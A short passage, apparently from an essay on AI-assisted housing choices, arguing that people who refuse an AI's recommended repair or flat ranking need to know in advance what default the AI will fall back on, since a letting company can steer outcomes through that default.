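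A person should also be able to refuse a repair and see the flats unranked. But if the AI still has to act after they refuse, whoever sets its default can also steer the result. A letting company that books C whenever a customer declines to choose has as much control as one that adjusts the weights, so the person needs to know the default before they refuse.
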